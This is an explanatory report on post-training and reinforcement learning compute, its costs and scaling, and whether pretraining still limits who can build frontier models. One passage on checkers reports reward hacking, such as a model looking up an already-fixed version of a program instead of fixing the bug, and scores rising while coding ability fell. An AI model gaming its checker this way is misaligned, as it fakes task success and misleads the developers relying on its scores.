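# Post-training, inference-time compute and whether pretraining still limits who can build frontier AI models

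## The three places where compute is spent, and what "bottleneck" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy the model, run it and train it further. Training and running a model both take a lot of arithmetic, which engineers call compute and count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

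For several years developers improved their best models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training. Since late 2024 much of the gain has come from later stages, and Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, describes improvement as increasingly coming from what happens after pretraining. Several companies also publish the weights of strong models. Could a developer without a very large cluster of chips download such a model, do the later stages itself, and reach the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models? If so, more companies and countries can produce models able to give serious help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than a count of giant data centres would suggest. A common reply is that pretraining remains the bottleneck, but whether that is right depends a good deal on what "bottleneck" means.

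### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Pretraining starts from random weights. An algorithm has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and other data, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions on held-out text. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Because it continues text, it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

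Post-training covers all training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. When a program can score the rollouts, by comparing a mathematical answer with the key or running code against tests, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards.

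Inference-time compute is the compute a developer or user spends running the finished model. The weights no longer change, but the model can write out longer reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which some procedure picks one. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, reports how a version of o1 did on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With 50 submissions per problem the model scored 213 points, and with 10,000 it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

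The stages are not fully separate. RL consists largely of inference, because the model has to generate every rollout before it can be scored. RL on reasoning also tends to make models write much longer answers, so each use costs more.

### Counting the operations

Two short formulas cover most of the counting. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived them from the structure of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. To process one token the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per training token and, for D tokens of text:

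C ≈ 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares the 6ND approximation with a detailed count of operations for six models. The detailed totals ranged from 1% below 6ND to 10% above it.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because the company published the inputs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so N counts only the parameters that a given token uses, called active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in total, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would inflate the answer eighteenfold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws,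 and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10^24 from its own cost model, which is close enough to trust the order of magnitude.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 2N FLOP, or 74 billion, to generate a token, so a 10,000-token answer takes less than a billionth of the compute used in pretraining. Over many answers, though, the total can match pretraining. Because pretraining takes 6ND FLOP, this happens once the model has generated 3D tokens, three times as many as it trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens. RL takes about 2N FLOP to generate each token of a rollout and 6N to train on it, or roughly 8N per token before overheads.

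The 2N figure underestimates the compute needed for long outputs, because the network also compares each new token with the earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, this extra work equals the 2N once the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). They could ignore it because most of their runs used passages of 1,024 tokens, but reasoning models can write tens of thousands.

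What does pretraining compute buy? Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, which people usually call the Chinchilla scaling law after the model that they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and a finite body of text, and both fall as power laws. If a developer splits compute well between parameters and data, the loss above E shrinks as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) sets out. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit was faulty and refitted the formula. They got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which make the combined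 power about −0.18. Ten times the compute then removes about a third of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 2,400 times.

The formula predicts only loss, and small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model gets right, so these numbers don't show that pretraining is a poor use of compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

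The law has held up reasonably well. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla form still fits several large collections of training runs closely, although a modified formula mostly predicts new runs better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the accompanying rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models far past that ratio, accepting less efficient pretraining because small models are cheaper to run at inference.

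### From larger pretraining runs to o1 and DeepSeek-R1

For about four years, most of the field used scaling laws to decide how to spend compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most new compute into larger models, and the largest grew from the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 to the 530 billion of MT-NLG while the training text stayed near 300 billion tokens. After Chinchilla, the text grew too. Companies such as Google, Meta and xAI built clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Then, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scorer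 raised it to 93%. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more computation per answer, and that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. It did not disclose enough for outsiders to tell how much each contributed to the gain.

DeepSeek supplied the missing detail in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the existing base model of DeepSeek-V3, rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over several attempts brought it to 86.7%. The base model was the same throughout, so better pretraining can't explain the improvement. But some of it may have come from extra inference-time compute, because the model's answers grew steadily longer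 during training. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base in four stages: fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, RL, a second round of fine-tuning that also covered tasks such as writing, and a second round of RL. It released the weights of both models.

### Three claims behind one word

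Someone who calls pretraining the bottleneck may be making any of three claims. The share claim is that pretraining takes the largest share of the compute that goes into a model. The ceiling claim is that the base model limits what post-training and inference-time compute can achieve, so building the best model requires the best pretraining. The entry claim is that a developer without the resources for a large pretraining run cannot reach the frontier, even if it can download other developers' weights. People often confuse these claims and cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

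DeepSeek-V3 shows why that is a mistake. Of the 2.788 million chip-hours in DeepSeek's published accounts, pretraining took 2.664 million, or 96%. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, less than a fifth of one per cent. On those accounts, the share claim is true. They leave out earlier research, failed experiments and the making of the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training, so the true division was less lopsided. But DeepSeek then published the weights. Suppose a university laboratory downloads the base model and spends 10^23 FLOP on RL. About 97% of the compute behind the resulting model is still pretraining, and the laboratory paid for none of it. For a developer content with that level of capability, the entry claim fails even though the share claim holds.

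Suppose a richer company takes the same base model and uses 10^25 FLOP for RL, three times the compute used for pretraining. Pretraining is now about a quarter of the total, so the share claim is false. The ceiling claim could still be true if, for example, the model's scores level off halfway through the run while a rival with a stronger base model and the same RL budget keeps improving. This could plausibly happen because RL of the kind DeepSeek used strengthens successful attempts, and if the base model never solves a problem, there are no successes to strengthen. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, made the related observation that o1 was still built on a fixed set of pretraining data. This is a reason to expect some dependence on the base model, but it does not show where the limit is or whether anyone is near it.

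The entry claim matters most for companies and countries outside the leading group, and it also depends most on the other claims. If base models set a ceiling on what post-training can achieve, a newcomer's prospects depend on how the best downloadable base model compares with those that leading developers keep private. If developers are not yet near such a ceiling, the obstacle is instead getting what RL requires: chips for rollouts, suitable tasks and people who know how to run it. DeepSeek-R1 tested the method but not whether an outsider could use it, because DeepSeek had pretrained the base model itself.

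A newcomer might also avoid the problem by pretraining cheaply. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) stresses that DeepSeek used only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and presents this as evidence that smaller teams can compete. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost about $5.6 million, again excluding the research that preceded it. The resulting model was comparable to GPT-4o, which was near the frontier in late 2024, but frontier models have improved a lot since then.

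The supply of downloadable models has changed too. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, cites Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese developers, as recent examples of strong models with published weights. The list also includes his argument that open models will stay constantly behind closed ones. Open models can be strong and still trail closed ones, so the entry claim depends on how far behind the frontier a developer starts when it downloads its base model, and on whether post-training closes that gap faster than the leading developers, who use the same methods on better bases, can reopen it.

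## How reinforcement learning on reasoning works and what a run costs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm and has kept using it for its later models. A developer that downloads a base model and wants to add reasoning will probably run GRPO or a similar algorithm, so GRPO's steps are a good guide to what that developer has to pay for.

### One step of GRPO

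Given a mathematics problem with a known answer, the current model writes several independent rollouts, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each rollout's reward gives its advantage, which is +0.75 for the two correct rollouts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

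In *DeepSeek-R1* the formula also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The standard deviation here is 0.43, so dividing by it makes the advantages +1.73 and −0.58. This division gives rare successes more weight, and a single success in eight would get +2.65. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a model DeepSeek released that December, uses only the subtraction, which would give that single success +0.875.

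For each token, the update tries to increase this quantity:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout, so it starts at 1. Clipping holds ρ within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2, a token in a successful rollout earns nothing more once it has become 20% more probable. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Without limits of this kind, a few lucky rollouts could pull the model a long way.

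Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that GRPO replaced, usually trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need that network. But the training signal is sparse, because a rollout of 20,000 tokens gets one score for all its steps, good and bad, whereas in pretraining every token has its own correct answer.

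The model learns nothing from a group of eight rollouts if all of them succeed or all of them fail, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups of eight and 27% of groups of 64. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers in a 2026 study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Which tasks are useful therefore depends on what the model can already do, and a developer needs a supply of harder ones as training goes on.

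### From rollouts to FLOP and dollars

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a run as problems per step, times rollouts per problem, times steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

The FLOP follow from the number of tokens. At 2N to write each token and 6N to train on it, where N is the number of active parameters, T sampled tokens cost:

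C ≈ 8NT

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts compute in a similar way, adding the compute for generating responses and training on them to the 6N per token of pretraining. The 8N is a minimum for plain GRPO. Calculating the KL term requires the reference copy's probabilities for the same tokens, which takes another 2N, and some systems use 2N more to recompute the probabilities under the model that generated the rollout. Developers can avoid the reference copy's 2N by dropping the KL penalty, and DeepSeek found that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better.

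Suppose a company downloads a model with 32 billion active parameters and uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP for RL, about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Each sampled token takes 8 × 32 billion, or 2.56 × 10^11, FLOP, so the company can sample about 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 59 million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each. That is eleven times as many rollouts as R1-Zero had.

The cost of a run depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the FLOP by peak speed times utilisation and multiply the resulting hours by the rental price. An H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 10% utilisation, the company's run takes about 840,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.7 million at $2 an hour. With 2,048 chips, it would finish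 in 17 days. The cost falls to $0.8 million at 20% utilisation and rises to $3.4 million at 5%. A mid-sized company could easily afford this, although the estimate covers only a single run that works the first time.

### What open-weight developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's own bill for R1 was much smaller. The version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 reports that R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 chip-hours, and that R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 chip-hours. Making the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. This is about 5% of the 2.788 million chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3, and Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the same percentage. The total excludes the trial runs that DeepSeek did first with a smaller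 model of 30 billion parameters.

The share was even smaller when measured in FLOP. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, a guess that fits DeepSeek's description of their length, the run used 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 0.5% of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

By December 2025 DeepSeek was spending more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of over 10% of the pretraining cost, and one passage attributes that share to RL alone. If the comparison is with the original V3 pretraining run, that share is more than 266,000 chip-hours, or over $530,000. The money covered several models. DeepSeek used RL to train a separate specialist model in each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, and trained the final model on the specialists' outputs. The final model then went through thousands of further RL steps on a mixture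 of tasks. The paper lists too little post-training compute as one of three reasons why open models trail closed ones on hard tasks, and DeepSeek expected more RL to bring further improvement.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process but merges the specialists differently. The final model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times V3's. If RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, it would take nearly 10^24 FLOP. An RL budget can therefore triple while remaining the same fraction of pretraining compute, and an outsider who wants to match it needs the absolute amount of compute.

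Other open-weight developers have used similar amounts of compute or less. According to Lambert's textbook, the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs (the chips used for most AI training). That is about 134,000 GPU-hours, close to the total for R1. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Alibaba's Qwen team used an amount of compute for post-training equal to about 5% of its pretraining compute.

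When a developer starts from somebody else's base model, RL can be the largest part of its own training compute, but the share varies widely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining (further next-token training of an existing model), 17,200 of supervised fine-tuning and only 763 for the released RL run, which lasted 40 steps. RL was 1.4% of that total. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours of RL with verifiable rewards and 327 for all other training combined, so RL took 84%.

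Failed runs and experiments add to the compute needed. The Cantonese team lost 775 GPU-hours to failed attempts, which added nearly half again to the total for its successful RL runs. According to Lambert's textbook, a single experiment in research on scaling RL takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to learn how best to divide rollouts between problems and steps, with models of only 4 to 8 billion parameters. But they published their results, so a newcomer doesn't have to repeat all of that work.

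### Why RL needs different hardware

Chips run less efficiently in RL than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning and 5–20% for RL, although the appendix to the same article gives 1–10% for RL. Neither RL range was measured. A rough calculation from DeepSeek's disclosures, using the rollout lengths guessed above, suggests that R1-Zero's chips ran at about 2–4% of their 16-bit peak, compared with about 35% during V3's pretraining. The lower range therefore looks more realistic for that run, and on that basis the $1.7 million in the worked example could be too low by a factor of two or more.

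The main cause is generation. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once because the text already exists. When the model writes, it produces tokens one at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each one. Generating many rollouts together lets them share each read, but the chip still spends much of its time waiting for data.

Long rollouts increase the share of time spent on generation. In the main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81% of the time of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, although by the 8N formula it accounts for only a quarter of the operations. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and these took up most of the clock time. In an earlier stage, where steps took one to two minutes, generation took only 37% of the time for the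 smaller model and 23% for the larger.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models for national use, estimates utilisation of 85% for continued pretraining and 35% and 56% for its two RL stages. The 85% figure is so far above Epoch's range that it is probably based on a looser measure, such as how busy the chips were. Even so, the lower RL figures also suggest that RL uses chips less fully than pretraining does.

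Generating rollouts doesn't require a tightly connected cluster. In pretraining, the chips split each batch of text and have to combine their corrections to the weights before the next step can begin, so one slow link delays all of them. Rollouts don't depend on each other. The machines that generate them need a recent copy of the weights, and for each rollout they send back the text, its score and the token probabilities, usually less than a megabyte. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time for R1-Zero and made 16 updates from them, so it could send out new weights once every 16 updates.

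With this arrangement, though, later updates learn from text that a slightly outdated model wrote, and training can become unstable if the gap grows. For V3.2, DeepSeek ignored failed rollouts whose text had become much less probable under the updated model, and sent each token through the same parts of the network in training as during generation. For V4, it built a rollout service that tolerates faults and can give up its machines to other jobs. These methods don't prove that a developer could spread a frontier-scale run across many small sites. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so each group of machines still needs many well-connected chips to hold the model. But where generation takes more than 80% of the time, most of the hardware could be ordinary inference servers, and only the part that updates the weights needs the fast network.

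### Tasks, checkers and simulated environments

RL requires tasks for the model to practise on, as well as compute. Each task consists of an instruction and a checker, which is a program or model that scores the result. Many tasks also need an environment for the model to act in, such as a code repository, a copy of a shopping website or a simulated spreadsheet.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible for unusually complex software work. For the environments in which models practice tasks, Kourabi and Patel give a price of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product like Slack. The same environment can be used for hundreds of tasks and to train later models. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared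 ones, so a newcomer pays much less if it is willing to train on the same tasks as its competitors.

These prices can exceed the compute bill. DeepSeek lists about 85,000 tasks for training V3.2 to use tools. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would have cost $17 million to $170 million, while renting chips for a tenth of V3's pretraining would cost about $530,000. DeepSeek avoided this expense by having models build most of the tasks. For nearly 25,000 coding tasks, it collected reports of software faults and their fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An automated system then installed each program and kept it only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no other tests. For 4,417 more general tasks, such as planning a trip within a complicated budget, a model wrote the task, a solution and a program to check solutions, then made the task harder step by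 step. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

Automatically built tasks can be hard. On a sample of 50 of the general tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 solved 12%, and the best closed model that DeepSeek tested solved 62%. Hard tasks can be built automatically because a checker can be much simpler than a solution, but this may not work in fields where judging good work takes an expert. Even in programming, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out, some of the many solutions that pass the tests are better engineered than others.

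Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that saving money on tasks is a mistake. It assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task per run, and that each task is used five times, for a total of $2,400 of compute. If that is right, a poor $200 task wastes far more money than it saves. However, Mechanize sells RL environments, and its figures tend to be high for a developer using an open model. It attributes the 64 rollouts per task to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, the formulas above give a cost of about $1.40 per million tokens at 10% utilisation, not $15. That is an underestimate for such long rollouts, but even at several times that price, an expensive task could cost more than the compute spent on it.

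Good checkers are harder to buy. People at developers and suppliers told Barber and Denain that their main worry was reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the program where the bug is already fixed. DeepSeek had a similar problem with R1. When a second model scored answers for helpfulness, the scores could keep rising while performance on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage. For reasoning, it relied on fixed rules, which are harder to fool and almost free to run. In the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, scoring took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. *Thomson*, by contrast, reports that language models judged the answers, which took 32 additional B200 chips throughout each RL stage.

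A newcomer can buy some of this expertise. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, an American supplier, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to RL environments contributed a good deal to the two developers' recent models. But one founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, because adding examples to a fine-tuning set is much easier than building a large RL system.

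## What additional reinforcement learning compute buys

A developer with the chips, tasks and checkers for RL still has to decide how long to train. For pretraining, developers can use the Chinchilla law to estimate roughly how much a model will improve with ten times the compute. RL on language models had no real equivalent until October 2025, when a group at Meta and several universities published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The group used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, and combined the methods that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

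### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues used a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 of them out of training. Every 100 steps the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times, and the share of correct attempts was its pass rate. After roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the pass rate R followed this formula:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start and C is the compute spent so far. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, and is unrelated to the advantage in GRPO. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems, so changing either can change the ceiling.

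The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a much smaller model. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 64.5% (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours), and the second half followed it closely. A power law, the form that works for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% on the same data. On the S-curve, the share of the possible gain made by 50,000 GPU-hours is 1/(1 + (10,909/50,000)^1.70) = 0.93, so the model had made 93% of its possible gain halfway through the run. The last column of the table illustrates the shares by assuming a starting pass rate of 25%.

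| GPU-hours | Share of possible gain | Added by the last doubling | Pass rate, if it began at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 56% | | 47.0% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 points | 56.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 13 points | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 points | 63.6% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 2 points | 64.2% |

Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute removes about two-thirds of the remaining gap between the run's performance and its ceiling. The run soon gets so close to the ceiling that more compute adds almost nothing. At that point, a developer would gain more from raising the ceiling than from training longer.

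Several choices raised the ceiling. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the ratio ρ in the GRPO formula. Computing the last layer at 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling. GRPO's clipping can discard the learning signal from a token whose probability has moved too far, whereas CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps the signal and caps its weight. Larger batches and longer rollouts helped too. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but C_mid rose from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so the change is worthwhile only with much more training. The highest ceiling, 71%, came from a larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

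Other choices mostly affected training speed. These included how to average the loss over tokens, whether to divide advantages by their standard deviation, and whether to penalise long answers. Letting the machines that generate answers keep running, instead of waiting for each round of training to finish, also made training much faster. Its effect on the ceiling is less clear. The main results show similar ceilings with and without it, but according to an appendix it raised the ceiling.

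The two groups are not clearly distinct. Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version ended within about two percentage points of the same ceiling, which is no more than the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model at this stage, presumably because other parts of the recipe guarded against the same instabilities.

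A newcomer would benefit from copying the finished recipe. In the same tests, a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones, so a developer that can run only short trials could easily choose a method that does worse at scale.

The forecasts extended by a factor of only two to three, and mostly covered mathematics. One run that mixed mathematics and code produced equally clean curves for both. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the field tested. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained much smaller networks to play two video games and rated them by Elo score, the system used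 for chess players. Ratings rose by about 224 and 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and predictions held as far as 100 times beyond the fitted range. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the agent with more compute would do better about 80% of the time. The average game score was much less predictable, and in one game the best network size did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect a scaling law for every environment.

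### Dividing a fixed budget

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how a developer divides up its rollouts. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of rollouts fixed and varied the number of problems per step, rollouts per problem and training steps. They used an easy set of problems, which the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most about 6% of the time.

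With a small compute budget, the model improved fastest when runs used few rollouts per problem and many training steps, but those runs levelled off early. With larger budgets, more rollouts per problem worked better, up to about 512 on the easy set and fewer on the hard one. On easy problems, the extra rollouts made the model more consistent, so it got all four attempts right more often. On hard problems, they helped it solve more problems at least once in four attempts. Past a certain point, though, the extra rollouts went to problems the model never solved, and it was better to use the compute for more training steps.

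One reason to use many rollouts per problem is that an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. More rollouts per problem spread the progress more evenly. Varying the number of rollouts per problem changed the validation score by 9% on the easy set and 3% on the hard one, while varying the number of problems per step changed it by about 2% on either set.

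DeepSeek gave R1-Zero 16 rollouts per problem. With the same total number of rollouts, it could have used 64 per problem and taken a quarter as many steps. Cheng and colleagues' results make that worth trying, but they tested only small models, and the best number of rollouts per problem differed between models and problem sets. In ScaleRL, varying rollouts per problem over a much narrower range, from 8 to 32, had almost no effect when the total per step was kept constant.

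Developers also need more training problems to make good use of more compute. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500, it stopped improving at 256, and more rollouts led to overfitting, where the model gets better at its training problems but worse at new ones. A developer that increases its chip budget tenfold may therefore have to spend more on training problems too.

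### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

None of these experiments approaches the scale of the leading companies' runs, which the companies keep secret. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used the few charts that OpenAI has released to try to estimate the returns to additional reinforcement learning compute.

He starts with two charts from the launch of o1, which plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam against RL compute and against inference compute per answer. Both use logarithmic compute scales that cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference and from about 33% to 66% with more RL. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take about 10,000 times more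 compute (100 × 100). That figure comes from rounding the slope to half, and the percentages themselves give about 4,000.

Ord then checks the estimate against later models. In a chart from o3's launch, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, which is close to the estimated slope. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar amount, but this fits the pattern only if OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold again, and it has not disclosed whether it did. Kourabi and Patel claim that all three models used the same base, GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining does not explain the gains. Better tasks and algorithms may explain part of them, in which case the return on compute alone was lower than these comparisons suggest.

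The comparison with pretraining is shakier. Ord uses two older estimates, one of them from board games, that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. To convert inference to RL, he again doubles the number of factors of ten, from three to six, so the same increase in training compute would be worth about a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It accepted that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than further RL. But it treated the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because the slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on their axes. Ord found a version of the o1 charts with relative values on the axes, which answers part of the objection, but not the shortage of points.

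Epoch AI also thinks that RL has become more efficient since o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of its costs, and ScaleRL's curve climbs more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. Ord's estimate is very sensitive to such changes. If the RL line became twice as steep and the inference line stayed the same, a hundredfold increase in RL would help as much as a hundredfold increase in inference. ScaleRL doesn't show that this has happened at the frontier, because its runs were far smaller and a steep curve can reach its ceiling sooner. Still, Ord's figure is better evidence about o1 and o3 than about a run planned today. An exchange rate between RL and inference also leaves out the tasks that RL can make possible and that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

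### How little a long rollout teaches

One possible reason for the poor returns is that each rollout provides so little information. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In pretraining, each token gives the model up to about 16 bits at first and about 3 once it has learned to predict text well. A rollout that a checker marks right or wrong gives at most 1 bit. If the rollout is 10,000 tokens long, as it may be, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than the 3 bits from pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the difference is 100 times larger. A rollout averages a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and at a 2% success rate the average falls to about 0.14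 bits.

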